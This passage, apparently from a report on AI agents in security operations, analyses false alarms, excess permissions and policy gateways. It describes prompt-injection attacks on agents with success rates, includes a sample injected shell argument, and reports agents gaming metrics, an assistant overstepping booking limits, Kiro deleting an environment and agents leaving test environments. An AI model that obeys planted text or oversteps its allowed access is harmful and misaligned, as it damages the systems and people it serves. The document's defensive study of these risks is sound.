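Every OpenSec episode has an intruder in it. In a real SOC, nearly all alerts are harmless, and the few false flags among them can easily outnumber the true ones. Suppose 1% of alerts are real, and the agent flags 95% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 alerts, 100 are real and 9,900 are harmless. The agent flags 95 of the real alerts and 495 of the harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags are right:

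P(real | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

If the agent only sorts alerts, analysts read 590 of them instead of 10,000 and miss five real ones. If it isolates a laptop for every alert it flags, it acts on 95 real alerts but also makes 495 needless isolations.

Making the agent better at spotting attacks hardly changes this. If it flagged all 100 real alerts, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of harmless alerts would instead raise that share to 49%. The proportion of alerts that come from attacks matters just as much. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, 225 of the 1,247 alerts came from attacks, and 81% of the flags from an agent with the original error rates would be correct. So a vendor's claim that 81% of its agent's flags are correct is of little use to a SOC that doesn't know how many of the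 test's alerts were real.

A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If each check had the original error rates and the agent flagged an alert only when both checks did, the share of correct flags would rise from 16% to about 78%. The agent would miss about 10 of the 100 real alerts instead of five.

A model that reviews its own work does not provide an independent check. Tsegai and colleagues tried two methods in which the model reviewed its decision with its earlier reasoning still in the input. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. The other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

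All five common agent designs in that study were too quick to close alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Often an agent searched for activity around an alert, found nothing, and closed the alert, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing.

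Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent directs the search and makes a decision, another challenges that decision without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a judge decides between them or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. With the same underlying model as the other designs, AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the others.

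The test was easy in one respect, so AIDA may do less well elsewhere. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A SOC could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules.

An agent can also contain the right machine but leave the cleanup unfinished. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers, along with the alerts from each, and asked for an account of the intrusion and a cleanup plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model dealt fully with any of the ten servers. The agents tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. They were also worse at finding how the intruder kept access to the server than at finding the intrusion itself (58.8% against 75.4%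 on average). On a live server, an agent might kill a malicious program and report success without removing a scheduled task that restarts the program that night.

### Pursuing the goal beyond its intent

An agent can read all the evidence correctly and still do harm if its goal leaves out something that people care about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates require restarts, which count as downtime, so an agent with permission to change the update settings can turn the updates off. Uptime improves, but known vulnerabilities stay open to intruders. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but defeats its purpose.

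GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), citing ABC News, describes a case that came to light in Australia in August 2026. An AI assistant made changes in a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. These actions achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved them.

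The Directorate responded by repeating its advice on low-risk tasks and human approval, which it considers especially important where an agent's actions could affect other users. It also told organisations with online services to expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses in those services. Both warnings fit the case, since few people would think to tell an assistant to leave other customers' places alone, and the booking system evidently accepted changes that its own rules should have blocked. GovTechReview doesn't explain why the system accepted them.

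The metrics a SOC uses to judge its own work can encourage the same behaviour, even in an agent that reads the telemetry correctly. If the company tells the example agent to keep the number of open alerts low, the agent can succeed by closing alerts it has barely investigated. If the company rewards fast containment, the agent can isolate a laptop at the first odd log entry.

OpenSec's own scoring has a gap of this sort. It limits the penalty for wrong containment and doesn't penalize letting the attack continue, so a model that contains nearly everything can still score well. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score of the four models despite taking a wrong action in 65% of its episodes. Barnes acknowledges the gap and advises against judging an agent's fitness for deployment by the total score alone. A small model that Barnes trained on the components of this score took a wrong containment action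 in 70% of episodes and filed its report in only 25%. Barnes suspects the design of the rewards caused this, but one early experiment with a small model can't show that the model was exploiting them.

An attacker can exploit an agent's readiness to accept a shortcut. Pasquini and colleagues call their planted text "adversarial reward-hacking" because it offers the agent an easy and plausible way to complete its task.

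### What a better model would change

A better model should reduce the danger from planted text, but progress is uneven. The AI Oops attack succeeded in 96% of trials against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1, and the best results in *LogJack* come from even newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 detected planted text in 128 of Shah's 160 trials, compared with 115 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Opus was the one that sometimes issued the planted command.

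Better models should also make fewer errors of judgement, such as misreading logs, and any cut in false flags makes a large difference when real alerts are rare. But a better model still lacks information that the telemetry leaves out, such as the company's backup schedule. Skill at finding the threat doesn't guarantee restraint either, as GPT-5.2's results in OpenSec show. A SOC may gain more by reorganising the work than by using a better model. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the main model scored 0.958 with the AIDA design and at most 0.744 with the other designs on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, scored 0.952 with AIDA.

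Of the causes of harmful actions, an agent pursuing its goal further than intended is the one that a better model may not reduce. A model that better understands what people want might realise that a gym member doesn't want a stranger removed from the waiting list. But a more capable model can also find more routes to its goal, including weaknesses in other systems that a weaker model would miss. In 2026, some agents undergoing security tests left their test environments. Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger. Either way, an assistant whose account could change only its own user's bookings would have been unable to remove anyone else's.

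## How tools end up with more access than the task needs

Agents mostly get more access than they need because people take shortcuts to save time when setting them up, connecting them to other software or giving them new work. An agent does its job just as well with the extra access, so nobody has an immediate reason to remove it.

### Where the extra access comes from

The quickest way to get an agent running is to let it use a person's account. If an administrator sets up the example agent under her own login, it can do everything she can, including resetting passwords and changing firewall rules. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, says he first asks whether an agent has its own identity or depends on a user's permissions. He argues that an agent should have less access than the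 person it works for, because it may use that access in ways nobody anticipated. Immuta sells software that controls access to data, so Scott has a commercial interest in this advice.

Giving the agent its own account avoids that problem, but the account's token (a string of characters that software uses instead of a password) may work across a whole platform. The system that manages the company's laptops probably manages its servers too. If it offers only a read-only role and an administrator role, an agent that needs to isolate laptops will get the administrator role.

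Connectors, which link an agent to other products, can also give it more access than the task needs. A connector for a ticketing system might let the agent edit and delete tickets when it only needs to read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. Suppose the company reassigns laptop 212 to the payroll team at noon and takes it off the agent's list. If the system checked permissions only when the agent started at nine, the agent can still isolate the laptop. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions that should have required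 a fresh check each time, and goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Some agents create sub-agents to do part of their work. If the example agent starts a sub-agent to decode a script and passes on its own token, the sub-agent can isolate machines, although decoding a script requires no access to them. Scott thinks a sub-agent should get only the access its task needs and lose it when the task ends. He also warns that a log may record only that a service account read some sensitive data, not who authorised this or why.

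Trials also leave unneeded access behind. A team that tests an agent for two weeks may give it broad permissions because nobody yet knows which ones it will need. If the trial succeeds, the agent goes into service with those permissions. After a failed trial, people may forget to close the agent's account.

### Counting the surplus

One way to measure surplus access is to count pairs of an action and a machine. The example agent needs to take three actions on 400 laptops, which makes 1,200 pairs. Suppose the company gives it an administrator token that allows 40 actions on all 1,000 machines:

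Access granted = 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 pairs

Surplus = (40,000 − 1,200) / 40,000 = 97%

The company could reduce the surplus by removing actions, machines or both:

| What the token allows | Pairs | Share the task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| 40 actions on 1,000 machines | 40,000 | 97% |
| 40 actions on 400 laptops | 16,000 | 92.5% |
| 3 actions on 1,000 machines | 3,000 | 60% |
| 3 actions on 400 laptops | 1,200 | 0% |

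By this count, removing the 37 unneeded actions reduces access far more than removing the 600 unneeded machines, but the count doesn't reflect how dangerous each pair is. The 3,000 pairs left after removing actions include isolating the mail server, while many of the 16,000 left after removing machines may be as harmless as reading a laptop's battery level. A company that mainly fears an outage might reasonably remove the machines first.

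A single pair can also matter more than all the others. Suppose the company cuts the token to the 1,200 pairs the agent needs, plus permission to reset passwords on one directory server. The surplus is now less than 0.1%, but anyone who gains control of the agent could reset an administrator's password and take over much of the network.

Even the 1,200 needed pairs would let the agent isolate all 400 laptops in the same minute, which almost no investigation would require. When the agent is investigating only laptop 212, it needs just three pairs, so under least privilege the other 1,197 are surplus until another case opens. The count is still a useful first check because a SOC can work it out from the account's settings without predicting what an attacker will do.

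### Why teams accept the surplus

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". A missing permission can stop an agent's work until somebody finds the right administrator and explains the problem. The permissions are also hard to list in advance because an agent chooses its own steps.

A missing permission does the most harm during an incident. Suppose the example agent detects at three in the morning that an intruder has moved from laptop 212 to a file server and is copying files. The agent can act only on laptops, so it alerts the analyst on call. The analyst needs half an hour to wake up, read the case and isolate the server, while the intruder keeps copying files. There seems to be little published evidence on how often this happens, but a team that has been through it once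 will understandably want to give its agent more access.

An agent with too little access gets blocked and annoys somebody the same day, while surplus access does no harm until something goes wrong, possibly years later and in another department.

The danger of blocking an agent mid-incident justifies some extra access, but much less than an administrator token provides. If the company has 50 file servers, letting the agent isolate them adds 50 pairs to the 1,200 it already needs. The administrator token adds 38,800, most of which would not have helped that night. The 50 extra pairs are also risky, since wrongly isolating a file server could stop a department's work. The company could decide beforehand which servers it would rather lose for an hour than leave to an intruder, and let the agent isolate only those.

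### How well models guard the access they have

Surplus access would matter less if models reliably refused to misuse it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, an environment for testing whether they do. It has ten real MCP servers, a common type of connector, which offer 122 tools for work such as managing cloud systems, databases, email and files.

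The researchers used a language model to generate 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools, and 50 hijacking requests. The hijacking requests aimed to steal or destroy data, disrupt cloud systems, tamper with users' work or exhaust resources, and each gave a plausible reason. They paired every ordinary request with five randomly chosen hijacking requests, producing 500 attacks for each combination of model and agent design. The attacks imitated prompt injections hidden in outside content.

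The study compared two agent designs. In one, called ReAct, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, as the example agent does. In the other, called Plan-and-Execute, it writes a complete plan before it starts. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
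| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped every model except DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues think a plan makes it easier for a model to recognise a planted request and keep to the original task. They also note that planning can make an agent less flexible. That would be a serious drawback in a SOC, where an investigator can't plan the whole investigation before seeing the evidence.

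The models were more cautious about requests that could do irreversible damage, and sometimes asked for confirmation. But even with a plan, attempts to disrupt cloud systems succeeded 68% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures are a good reason not to rely on the model to protect its own access, but they don't show how much it would help to narrow that access. The researchers never varied the agents' permissions or tested any defences. They also don't explain how they decided that an attack had succeeded, and none of the tasks was a security investigation. Newer models may do better, as some did in *LogJack*.

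Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and the *LogJack* results suggest the opposite.

The ordinary requests involved about three connectors on average, but each hijacking request used no more than two. Removing the connectors an agent doesn't need may therefore still leave it with enough access for a damaging attack, especially if the remaining connectors can write as well as read.

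### The patching agent and the firewall logs

The agencies' patching agent has write access across the file system, and it deletes firewall logs when an insider asks it to. An organisation might grant such broad access because patches change files in many places and listing them all takes work. But installing patches doesn't require permission to delete firewall logs. Those logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide the insider's other actions.

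The organisation could have prevented the deletion by checking whether the insider, who was outside the privileged IT group, had the right to request it. It could also have denied the agent write access to the logs. Checking the requester would not stop a malicious member of the IT group, and might not stop an injected instruction that arrived during an authorised job. Denying write access would stop the deletion in all these cases, with the small drawback that someone else would have to clear out old logs.

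### The Trivy release pipeline

The patching scenario is hypothetical, but in March 2026 attackers exploited the broad access of a security tool called Trivy. Trivy is a free program, maintained by the company Aqua Security, that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build software. The tool's service account was used by ordinary automation rather than an AI agent, but a security agent's account could have the same weaknesses.

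According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), in late February the attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal a privileged token from Trivy's automated build system. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke them all at once, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The attackers could therefore have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

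On 19 March, the attackers used a service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy through its normal release process. They also replaced 76 of the 77 published versions of a companion tool that runs Trivy in build systems. The malicious software stole passwords and keys from the systems it ran on while still carrying out the usual scan, so users had little reason to notice. The malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours, and the altered companion tool for about 12.

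The attackers also tried to use the same service account to plant code in other Aqua Security projects. On 22 March, after the first attempt to shut them out, they published two more malicious versions of Trivy and released some of the company's internal code. Aqua has since tightened the permissions of its automated accounts and reduced its use of long-lived credentials. It says it has found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which have separate build systems and share no credentials with the open-source projects.

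One victim was the European Commission, which received a compromised version of Trivy through normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud systems on 19 March, five days before the Commission's SOC received its first alerts. The attackers stole about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails.

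The stolen key also had management rights over other Commission cloud accounts. A vulnerability scanner doesn't need such rights. CERT-EU has found no indication that the attackers moved into the other accounts. Removing the rights would have closed off a dangerous route but probably would not have prevented the theft, because the data came from the account the attackers had already compromised. Preventing it would have required the Commission to keep the key out of the scanner's reach or deny the key access to the websites' data. CERT-EU advises organisations to check which cloud keys their build systems can reach and to limit those keys to the minimum permissions.

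The full extent of the damage is harder to establish. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant counted more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments, but that number covers the attackers' whole campaign, which also involved software other than Trivy.

### The disruption linked to Amazon's Kiro

Press reports link an AI agent to a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The disruption affected a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* relays the *Financial Times*' account, which relied on unnamed employees. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes on its own, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

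The employees also said that Amazon often treats its AI tools like human operators and gives them similar permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although Amazon would normally require one.

Amazon denies that AI caused the disruption and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

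Neither side disputes that the engineer had too much access, but they disagree about whether it mattered that an AI agent was using it. In its public reply, Amazon did not say whether Kiro deleted anything, but it told the *Financial Times* that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't show whether a person would have done so. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for comparison.

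Kiro's default of asking for authorisation also offers limited protection, because an engineer can approve a harmful change or let the agent proceed without asking. The role's permissions then determine how much damage the agent can do. In a later post about separate incidents on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. It attributed that incident to a user error and said its systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". If Amazon is right about both cases, tighter limits on access would have reduced the damage even though the original mistakes were human.

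## Limiting what the agent is allowed to do

Besides reducing the permissions on an agent's account, a company can have a policy gateway refuse any tool call that the current case does not justify. A bad decision by the model then has no effect unless written rules permit it.

### One tool call, from request to record

The example agent works under its own account, which no person or other program uses, so the company can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's and can disable it without locking out an administrator. According to CyberScoop, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent a cryptographically secured identity, meaning that the agent's software proves its identity with a secret key instead of just supplying a name.

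The account has no standing right to isolate anything. When the case opens, a separate service issues a token that names the agent, the case and the person or system that started the work, in this case the SIEM. The software around the model then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works on one system for one kind of action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes this exchange and advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the model's input. Planted text can't trick a model into revealing a password it never received. Cloud providers already support parts of this process. AWS, for example, lets an agent request temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its account has, and use a different set for each tool.

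*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample policy in which permission to send a bank payment lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. An agent should need no longer than that to request an isolation. Short lifetimes make stolen credentials, like those in the Trivy case, less useful.

At 10:06 the model requests `isolate_machine("laptop-212")`. The policy gateway checks the action, the target, the time and the requester against its rules. It reads the case and the requester from the signed token, which the model can't alter, so only the action and the target depend on what the model wrote. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction for a shop's customer service agent. The customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token, but the order quantity comes from the model, so the rules must limit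 the quantity to acceptable values.

The gateway refuses any call that no rule allows. A company lists the few calls its agent needs, because nobody can list every harmful call in advance. The agent can't use a newly connected tool until someone writes a rule for it. AWS's gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

Finally, the gateway records the call, its decision and the result. These records let a company find out which tool call took laptop 212 offline. Refused calls belong in the record too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign that somebody has planted text in the telemetry.

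### A policy for the example agent

Written out in plain pseudocode, the rules for searching and for isolating a machine could look like this:

```
refuse every call unless a rule below allows it

allow search_events(machine)
    if agent is "laptop-security-agent"
    and the case is open
    and machine is in company_inventory

allow isolate_machine(machine)
    if agent is "laptop-security-agent"
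    and the requester is the SIEM or an analyst on duty
    and the case is open and less than 4 hours old
    and machine is in office_laptops
    and machine is the one named in the case
    and the agent has isolated fewer than 5 machines in the past hour

record every call, the decision and the reason
```

The rules for killing a process and quarantining a file would have much the same conditions. Now suppose the agent isolates laptop 212 and then reads a file name that looks like an order from the SOC to isolate the mail server. The gateway's record would show:

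```
10:06  case 5081  isolate_machine("laptop-212")   ALLOWED
10:07  case 5081  isolate_machine("mail-server")  REFUSED
       reason: not an office laptop; not the machine in the case
```

These rules let the agent change only one laptop per case, although its job covers 400. They also catch some accidental errors. If the agent mistakes laptop 87 for laptop 212 because the network has reassigned an address, the gateway blocks the request to isolate laptop 87.

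This works only if the case names the right machine. If the SIEM had identified the laptop by the reassigned address, the case would name laptop 87 and the gateway would approve isolating the wrong machine. The company should therefore identify the machine from a reliable source, such as the security software installed on it. *ToolFence* (2026) applies this idea to tool calls in general. A separate model call, which sees only the user's task and the tool descriptions, decides beforehand what value each sensitive argument must have, or which earlier result and field it must come from.

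AgentCap has a similar check, which refuses a sensitive argument if its value appears only in untrusted content. A SOC could not apply this check to every argument, because the name of an intruder's program may appear only in untrusted telemetry. It could require a trusted source for the machine's name but accept an untrusted one for the name of the process to kill. Killing the wrong process on laptop 212 would usually do less harm than isolating the wrong machine.

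### Why the model's instructions are not an access control

Without the gateway, nothing would stop a call that breaks these rules. Putting them in the model's standing instructions would be simpler, and a good model would probably follow them most of the time, but those instructions are in the same input as the attacker's text. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from staff of AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who write that "the model is never the control". AWS sells a policy gateway, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI, which sells models, also calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in its guide.

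*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured how putting a SOC's response rules in the prompt affects the response plans a model drafts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted plans for 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC, once with the rules in the prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans. The plans could use five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, and restore a machine. The rules required approval for restoring or isolating a machine. They also required the team to collect evidence before restoring a machine, and to isolate a machine that showed clear signs of a remotely controlled command line.

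Adding the rules reduced the share of plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

All the violations were restorations or isolations without recorded approval. The rise is less alarming than it looks because the models had to answer with a bare list of actions and so could not mark a step as awaiting approval. Claude may also have taken a rule about restoring machines as a hint to include restoration in its plan. Still, a SOC that added these rules to Claude's prompt to improve compliance would have reduced it.

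Barbieri and colleagues then passed every plan through a verifier, an ordinary program that applies the rules and always gives the same result for the same plan. It changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restorations. No plan lost a step that the SOC's analysts had taken in the same incident, but this was close to guaranteed because the analysts had taken none of the removed actions. The analysts' own plans broke no rules, but that comparison is also weak because the study lacked their approval records and inferred approval from the kind of task.

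The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the verifier improves plans. It does show that an outside check can enforce an approval rule regardless of which model drafted the plan or how the prompt affected it. Checking a whole plan can also reveal steps in the wrong order, such as restoring a machine before anyone has copied the evidence, though none of the 200 incidents triggered the rule against this.

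### Separating reading from acting

A company can also keep planted text away from the component that makes the dangerous calls. AWS recommends separating the agent that takes trusted actions from the agent that reads outside material, and giving the reading agent only read access.

In the example company, the reading agent would have only search tools. After investigating laptop 212, it would fill in a short form with the case number (5081), a verdict, a proposed action from a list, and the numbers of the supporting log records. The acting component would receive the form, look up which machine belongs to that case, and send the call to the gateway. A few lines of ordinary code can do this without a language model. The acting component never processes the laptop's file names or scripts, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly by planting text in them.

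The separation would be much weaker if the acting component were a second model and the form included a paragraph of explanation. The paragraph might repeat the attacker's words, and Pandey and Bhujang found that planted text easily spoils a model's summaries. The reading agent can still write an explanation, but the explanation should go to the analysts, not to the acting component.

A manipulated reading agent can also fill in the form wrongly. A false diagnosis like those in the AI Oops attack could lead it to give a harmless laptop the verdict "malicious", and the acting component could not detect the error. The separation limits the attacker to a few permitted values, whereas without it they could influence any call the model might write.

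The SANS and AWS guidance adds that no single component should have all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The reading agent needs the first two to investigate, so the company has to use network limits to stop it from sending anything out.

Some research designs separate the two jobs more strictly. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) cites CaMeL, which keeps trusted control apart from untrusted data. CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request, so outside data can't change them. This works better for a request to pay a particular bill than for an investigation, where each step depends on evidence from the one before.

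### Letting the model choose only from a fixed list

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system in which the model can't write commands. (XDR, short for extended detection and response, is software that watches machines and acts on them.) The model examines an incident and picks from six actions: block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the system's central server builds from a template. It also supplies the action's argument, such as the address to block.

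The server then turns the choice into a command for the right operating system. It checks that the action is on the list and that the argument has the correct form. It also checks that the finished command uses an approved program and contains none of the special characters that could start a second command. Suppose planted text leads the model to give the address as `203.0.113.9; shutdown`. Software that pasted this straight into a command line might block the address and then turn the machine off. This server rejects the argument because it isn't a valid address. But if the model gives the address of the company's payment provider, the server accepts it because the form is correct.

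A text filter between the system and the model uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. One model call checks whether a message only describes an attack, such as a failed log-in, or contains an attacker's instructions. Another checks the model's reply for personal data and details of the company's network.

To test the filter, the researchers used 1,000 ordinary log lines and 200 planted texts. They took 150 of the texts from three public collections of requests that chatbots should refuse and placed them in realistic log formats. They also disguised such requests to make another 50, for example by encoding them or swapping in look-alike Cyrillic letters. The table compares the model working alone, the full filter, and two attempts to make the filter better or faster:

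| Set-up | Planted texts caught (of 200) | Ordinary lines blocked (of 1,000) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 (25.0%) | 0 | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 189 (94.5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 14.14 seconds |
| Full filter after simple pattern checks | 190 (95.0%) | 1 (0.1%) | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first, full filter only for suspicious texts | 116 (58.0%) | 0 | 0.18 seconds |

The full filter is slow mainly because a message that passes goes through three model calls in a row. A fourteen-second delay matters little when a person has to review the action anyway, but Koutidis and colleagues consider it too long for tasks such as approving log-ins. The small model removes the delay but misses 84 of the 200 texts.

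Ten of the 11 texts that got past the full filter came from HarmBench, one of the public collections. The filter missed a fifth of the 50 undisguised texts from that source. The eleventh text used look-alike letters, which the simple pattern checks catch. An attacker who writes in the style that is ambiguous to the filter can therefore expect to succeed much more often than the overall miss rate of 5.5% suggests. If each new text had an independent one in five chance of getting through, at least one out of ten would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The filter also gives nearly the same answer each time it checks the same text, so a text that works once will probably work again.

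The test may also overstate how well the filter works, because its planted texts were requests for harmful behaviour, which look suspicious in a log. The false diagnoses in the AI Oops attack look like ordinary log content, and most of them got past the filters that Pasquini and colleagues tried.

A SOC should therefore expect some planted text to reach the model, but the fixed list limits what that text can make the model do. The agent in the AI Oops demonstration proposed installing an attacker's software. Koutidis and colleagues' model can't propose that unless somebody has written a script template for it. The model could still disable an administrator's account or delete an important file, since both actions are on the list. The example agent's shorter list would give an attacker fewer actions to exploit.

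When the filter blocks a message, the main model never receives the alert. An intruder could exploit this by planting an obvious instruction to the model in their own activity, so that the filter blocks the alert about it. Blocked alerts should therefore go to an analyst.

Koutidis and colleagues also tried the system on live alerts from three simulated attacks: password guessing, a remotely controlled command line, and misuse of a valid account. From 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. For the password guessing, it proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, each time correctly, even though one alert contained planted text. The remote-control attack produced at least 14 alerts, but the model proposed only one action, killing a process, and took the process number from the wrong field. For the misused account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed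 disabling the account.

The researchers conclude that their limits contained both kinds of error. That is generous, because every action required a person's approval and the system carried out none of them, so the test never showed the limits protecting a running machine. The argument check would have rejected the wrong process number because it didn't have the expected form, but the number of another running process would have passed. The list kept the proposed response within bounds but could not make it adequate, since blocking an address does little against an intruder who has a working password and can come back from a different address.

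The whole system ran on one computer with one 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might choose better actions, but it could still direct a valid action at the wrong target, so the system would still need a check like the one in the example policy, which compares the target machine with the case.

### Fitting the rules to the task

The example agent needs only one set of rules because every case requires the same few actions. An agent with more varied work needs different permissions for different tasks, and ordinary access control cannot infer them from a request in plain English.

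In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules, while an ordinary program controls how they may change. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The software blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. The model drafts the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

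Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. A narrowing takes effect at once. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a setting that the company chose beforehand.

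Suppose the first policy for case 5081 lets the agent kill any process on laptop 212. When the records show that the suspicious command interpreter is process 4410, the model can limit the rule to that process without approval. If a planted file name later causes the model to add a rule for the mail server, the solver finds a call that the new rule would allow but the old policy would have refused, so the new rule has to wait for approval.

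Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, with malicious instructions planted in the data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many of their legitimate tasks. These tests deliberately simulated carelessness by having the software approve every expansion of the agent's permissions. When careful people reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed their approval.

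Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.5% even when the model never updated them. Those first rules are harder to trust in a SOC, because Progent treats the user's request as trustworthy, and a SOC case starts with an alert that may contain an attacker's words. The company would have to base the first rules on fields that the attacker can't write, such as the alert type and the machine's identity.

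Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, such as false evidence that leads the agent to isolate a harmless laptop when it has permission to do so. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile data may cause an update to loosen them. The solver addresses part of this objection, because the rules can't be loosened without approval. But it can't check whether the original rules were right, and it doesn't protect against an approver who agrees to everything.

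AgentCap produced a similar result with a newer model. With its checks in place, none of about 2,000 attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded across AgentDojo and a second benchmark. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, and they too warn that the guarantee is only as good as the policy. There are no published results from security investigations for either system.

### What strict limits cost

Somebody has to keep the list of machines the agent may act on up to date. If the company replaces its 400 office laptops every four years, about two change each week. Until someone updates the list, the agent can't protect the new laptop, and it keeps its rights over the old one, wherever that laptop ends up. The gateway could take the list from the company's inventory instead, but then anyone who can edit the inventory can give the agent rights over more machines.

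Rules can also have effects that their authors don't notice. Suppose the company lets an agent isolate any machine except servers, and an administrator changes the exception to "servers during office hours". The agent can now isolate servers at night, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. AWS describes a mistake of this kind and offers software that compares the old and new rules and reports which actions are now less restricted. Experts make such mistakes too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their own analysis software on their sample banking policy and found a permission that no agent could ever obtain.

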